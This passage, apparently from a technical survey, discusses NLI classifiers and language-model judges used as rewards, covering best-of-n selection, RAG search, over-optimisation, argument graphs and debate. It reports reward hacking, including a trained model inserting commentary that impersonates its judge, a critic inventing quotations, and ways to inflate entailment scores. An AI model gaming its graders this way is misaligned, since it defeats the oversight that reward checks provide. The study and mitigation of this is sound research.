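With 100 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase, and a candidate with the phrase wins whatever its quality. So the winner is worse on average than with ten candidates. With 1,000, about ten candidates contain the phrase, and selecting among them starts to improve the winner again. Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than a normal distribution implies, can have a similar effect, because with more candidates the top score is more likely to come from a huge error.

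An NLI probability can't exceed 1, which limits the size of any single error. But good answers and answers that exploit the scorer may both score 0.99, and choosing between them by score is then close to arbitrary.

### Searching for an answer that the evidence entails

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correcting RAG*, use an NLI classifier to guide a search. Their system does retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and a language model answers a question from them. One part chooses a varied set of documents. The other part uses Monte Carlo tree search, which works roughly as follows:

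1. Starting from the question, the program follows the branch that looks best, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the branch, the language model writes up to three continuations, and the program may also retrieve more documents.
3. The language model completes an answer, and RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scores it against the documents.
4. The program updates the average reward of every branch that led to the answer and starts again, for 24 rounds in all.

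For an answer with sentences $u_1, \dots, u_L$ and evidence snippets $e \in \mathcal{E}$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \left[ 1.0\, p_E(e, u_l) - 0.2\, p_N(e, u_l) - 2.0\, p_C(e, u_l) \right]$$

Xu and colleagues chose the weight of $-2.0$ as a severe penalty for contradiction. As the formula stands, however, the maximum removes most of that penalty. In one of their examples, the question is which of two magazines is older, and the search considers the false answer that The Weekly Standard dates from 1955. One document gives 1995, so the pair has a contradiction probability of 0.99 and a bracket of about $-2$. The other document is about a different magazine and is presumably neutral, which gives about $-0.2$. The maximum picks the neutral document, so the false sentence gets about $-0.2$, the same as a sentence that no document mentions. It would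 get the full penalty only if every snippet contradicted it. (The paper's own illustration assigns this answer a reward of $-1$, so the program may not follow the formula exactly. Xu and colleagues also report that a smaller penalty led to more invented content.)

The reward also averages over sentences, so copying from the evidence can raise an answer's score. A one-sentence answer that scores $-0.2$ rises to about 0.76 if four copied sentences follow it. The formula doesn't include the question either, so a true but irrelevant sentence scores as high as a relevant one. Only the language model's own tendency to answer the question works against irrelevant sentences.

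Xu and colleagues tested the system on six question-answering datasets, and the table shows averages. An exact match means the answer agrees with the reference answer, and attribution precision measures whether the cited evidence entails the claims.

| System | Exact match | Attribution precision | Contradiction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 25.8% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| With document selection | 34.5% | 0.58 | 0.13 |
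| With NLI-guided search | 31.2% | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| With both | 37.1% | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The last two columns exaggerate the benefit of the search because the same classifier supplied the reward and measures faithfulness. Exact match is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the classifier. The search improves exact match by 5.4 points on its own and by 2.6 points when added to document selection. These gains are real but much smaller than the rise in attribution precision from 0.52 to 0.82.

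More search did not reduce accuracy in Xu and colleagues' tests, though it helped little beyond 24 rounds. The F1 score for answers was 45.8 with 24 rounds and 46.1 with 64. They also argue that with unlimited rounds the search finds the answer with the highest reward. They state that this answer is also the most faithful one only if the classifier is close to an oracle, a condition that is hard to accept given the classifier's record on ANLI and on long text.

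### Rewards in training

Summarisation was an early test of entailment as a training reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summariser when an NLI model gave a high score for the article entailing the summary. Copying a sentence from the article is the safest way to earn this reward, and a short summary has fewer claims to get wrong. Roit and colleagues therefore checked whether greater consistency came with more copying or less information. The trained model's summaries were more faithful and more concise by both human ratings and automatic metrics. So an entailment reward can work, at least when the developer watches for these side effects.

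Optimising harder against any imperfect reward tends to fail eventually. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured the same effect with a language model as the judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of those judgments that accepted the answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

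The reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts correlated steadily less with the correct answers. The trained model had learned to insert commentary into its solutions, written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

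### Training through an argument graph

A developer can also put an argument graph between the scores and the reward. Some gradual semantics are differentiable, so a training algorithm can pass the error in the final verdict back through the graph to the scores.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, do this with a version of the argumentative LLMs described earlier. A separate scoring model assigns the arguments' base scores, and the claim always starts at 0.5. The system answers "true" if the claim's DF-QuAD strength $\hat v$ is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" in between.

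Training the scoring model takes two stages. It first learns to reproduce base scores that a prompted language model has assigned. It then minimises the squared error $(\hat v - v)^2$, where $v$ is 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. With the claim's base score fixed at 0.5, DF-QuAD reduces to

$$\hat v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v_s - v_a)$$

where $v_s$ and $v_a$ are the combined support and attack. The derivative of the loss with respect to a supporter's base score $s_i$ is then

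$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = (\hat v - v) \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - s_j)$$

with the product running over the other supporters. Attackers have the same formula with the opposite sign.

Suppose a true claim has supporters with base scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and an attacker with 0.4. Then $v_s = 0.8$, $v_a = 0.4$ and $\hat v = 0.7$. The derivatives are $-0.15$ and $-0.12$ for the supporters and $0.30$ for the attacker, so a training step raises both supporters' scores and lowers the attacker's. The step would be the same if the first supporter were made up and the attacker made a fair point. Over many claims, the scoring model can still learn which kinds of argument tend to accompany true claims, but no single example shows which argument was good. The signal also fades in large graphs. With ten supporters at 0.5 each, each supporter's derivative is scaled by the product of (1 − score) over the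 other nine, which is only about 0.002.

Freedman and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. The model writes several sets of arguments for the same claim. Each set earns a reward of 100 if the resulting strength leads to the right verdict, and less the further the strength is from the right range. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing convincing arguments on the correct side and weak ones on the other. If it does, the graph mostly displays a verdict the model had already reached.

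All the systems in the table use Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The first test set has 750 claims, split about equally among the three labels. The second, AVeriTeC, has 1,746 real-world claims, and the table reports balanced accuracy for it. Guessing would score about 33% on both.

| System | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked directly | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Fine-tuned to give the label | 65.9% | 44.6% |
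| Trained by reinforcement to give the label | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Graph with prompted base scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph with trained arguments | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Graph with trained base scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Graph with both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the base scores clearly worked better than prompting for them. The first training stage alone gave 58.8% and 41.0%, so nearly all the gain came from the verdicts. The advantage over direct fine-tuning on the mixed claims is within the margin of error.

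A correct label does not show that the scores behind it are right. Freedman and colleagues tested whether scoring models could rank arguments in an order of quality established with two other language models. Prompted scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with that order. The training that most improved verdicts on the mixed claims, to 67.7% accuracy, lowered the correlation to 0.709. Adding loss terms for ranking and for consistency across paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.921, but accuracy fell to 58.4%. The reference order is itself synthetic, so the exact correlations deserve some doubt.

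An advantage of the system is that its verdict follows from the displayed arguments and scores, which Freedman and colleagues describe as faithfulness by construction. A user can see exactly why it answered "true", though the reasons may not be good.

Freedman and colleagues do not train the edges, since each argument is a support or an attack according to the side for which the model wrote it. Gould and Toni (2026), in *Deep Arguing*, do train edge weights, though for tables and images and not for text. Each argument in their graph is a labelled example, such as a photograph of a ship. Examples with the same label can support each other and those with different labels can attack each other, so the labels fix the sign of every edge. A neural network learns the base scores, the weights of the edges and which way they point. An argument's strength $\psi_i$ comes from repeating

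$$\psi_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \tau_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\, \psi_j\Big)$$

for a fixed number of steps, where $\tau_i$ is the base score and $w_{ji}$ is negative for an attack. One extra argument stands for each class, and the class whose argument ends up strongest is the prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy of that prediction, plus penalties that discourage cycles and unnecessary edges.

At each step, the training signal for an edge is the signal reaching its target multiplied by the strength of its source. An edge gets no signal at that step if its source has zero strength or if attackers have pushed its target well below zero. So an early mistake can prevent the network from learning about other edges.

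The method was about as accurate as ordinary neural networks on most datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its F1 score was 84.0, compared with 82.7 for a network with the same image-processing layers. On the other datasets it was at most about 1.2 points behind, except on one of chess positions, where it scored 75.9 and the network 82.4. These scores are weak evidence of whether the edges are right, because the loss never compares an edge with anyone's judgement. It also isn't clear how strongly a picture of a truck, for example, should attack a picture of a ship.

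The relation between two texts has a correct label, or at least a human one, and training on verdicts can move the scorer away from it. Suppose a developer trained an edge scorer through DF-QuAD on the phone debate, with A1, the claim that phones are a hazard, labelled true. With all three edges correct, the squared error of A1's strength is 0.14. It falls to 0.06 if the scorer misses A3's attack on A1, and to 0.04 if it classifies that attack as a support. Training would therefore push the scorer to misclassify the only objection to a true claim. Adding a second loss term based on some human edge labels would counteract this.

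### Debate between language models

Debate is an attempt to make a weak judge harder to fool. One model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides after reading both.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether this produces more accurate rewards. They compared debate with a format in which the proposer argues for its answer unopposed, using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro F1 at labelling answers as correct or incorrect.

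| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and the last two changes are not statistically significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic alone distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge alone did. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage. When gpt-oss-20B, acting as judge, reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the critic had written.

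Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations, since both conditions held or failed together in all of them. But the practical advice is easy to follow, because a developer can measure whether a critic classifies answers better than the judge before using it. Most of the benefit in the successful pairings came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it rewards bad work. However, Elasky and colleagues did not train anything on these labels.

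Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and gave it one minus the proposer's reward, so that it was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak through many further training steps, which matters more.

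The judge's weaknesses also shaped what the critic learned. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, which this judge tended to favour, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 50–150 words. They also tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, but after training it objected and nitpicked just as much as one instructed to be adversarial. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

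An extra round of rebuttal helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. Showing the judge two solutions side by side instead of one led to faster exploitation, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging evidence about persuasion in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They evolved prompts for debaters without changing the models. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judge saw only the debate. Starting from 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception, they kept the better half of nearly every family in each generation and had a language model write variations. One version of the experiment rewarded strategies for winning debates, and the other rewarded pairs of strategies for leading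 the judge to the correct answer.

After 20 generations, the strategies selected for winning had gaps between training and test accuracy that were up to 13.94% smaller, and their test accuracy was as good or better. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, a strategy's win rating correlated at 0.892 with the judge's accuracy on test questions. This is some evidence that persuasion and truth go together, but the experiment used only ten questions. It also included a family of deliberately inept strategies, which probably inflated the correlation by adding points that were low on both measures. In an example run with 100 questions, rationality led for most generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. It would be useful to know what happens after generation 20.

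All these judges are language models, and only some of the conclusions carry over to NLI classifiers. The arithmetic of selection applies to any scorer. Training against a fixed NLI classifier would also very likely lead to outputs that exploit its errors, since crowd workers could find such errors with a few attempts each. The errors would be different, because a classifier doesn't follow instructions. Text that impersonates the judge should have no special effect on it, but repeated words and well-placed negations might.

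Whether a critic would help an NLI classifier is untested. It may not, because the classifier can't run a counterexample or check a calculation, and so resembles the judges that gained nothing from debate. The way scores are combined also matters. Xu and colleagues' reward takes the maximum score across snippets, so a critic who found a passage contradicting the answer could never lower it. A builder who wants criticism to count would have to score contradiction separately and handle the false alarms that accumulate over long documents.

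### Detecting and limiting over-optimisation

The simplest check is to score the selected texts with a second scorer that was not used to select them. In the normal model above, the winner among 100 candidates scores $3.5\sigma$ on the scorer used to select it. On a second scorer with equally large but independent errors, it would average $1.8\sigma$, which is its true quality. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score averages $2.7\sigma$ and still overstates quality by half. Two classifiers trained on MultiNLI will share many errors, so a held-out scorer should have different training data and preferably be a different kind of scorer. Xu and colleagues used exact match as their held-out scorer.

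Averaging several scorers before selecting a winner reduces the scoring errors. With five scorers and independent errors, the winner's expected quality rises from $1.8\sigma$ to $2.3\sigma$. With a correlation of 0.5 it rises only to $2.0\sigma$, and adding more scorers could not raise it above $2.05\sigma$. Sampling one judge repeatedly is the least effective form of averaging. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight readings of every solution, but the trained model still exploited the judge because all eight had the same weaknesses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles of separately trained reward models. The ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and more so when the models had also been pretrained separately, but some exploits survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors.

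Stopping early would avoid the decline in accuracy, but the developer can't tell from the reward when the decline begins, because the reward keeps rising. A modest set of labelled answers can reveal a large drop in accuracy but can't locate the peak. About 160 labelled answers from each of two versions are enough to notice a drop of ten points, while reliably telling 72.6% from 74.7% would take about 3,600 from each. (Using the same questions for both versions reduces these numbers somewhat.) The difficulty of locating the peak is a good reason to prefer methods like debate that make the exact stopping point less important.

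Human audits work best on the texts that won selection. In the earlier example, where a phrase appears in 1% of candidates, a reviewer who checks 100 random candidates will see about one case and may dismiss it, while one who checks 100 winners of best-of-100 selection will see about 63. The worst exploits are also easy to recognise once someone reads the output. When 90% of solutions contain commentary impersonating the judge, reading two of them gives a 99% chance of seeing it. Subtler errors, such as an entailment that fails because of one unsupported detail, require a reviewer who has the source text and enough time to compare it with the output.
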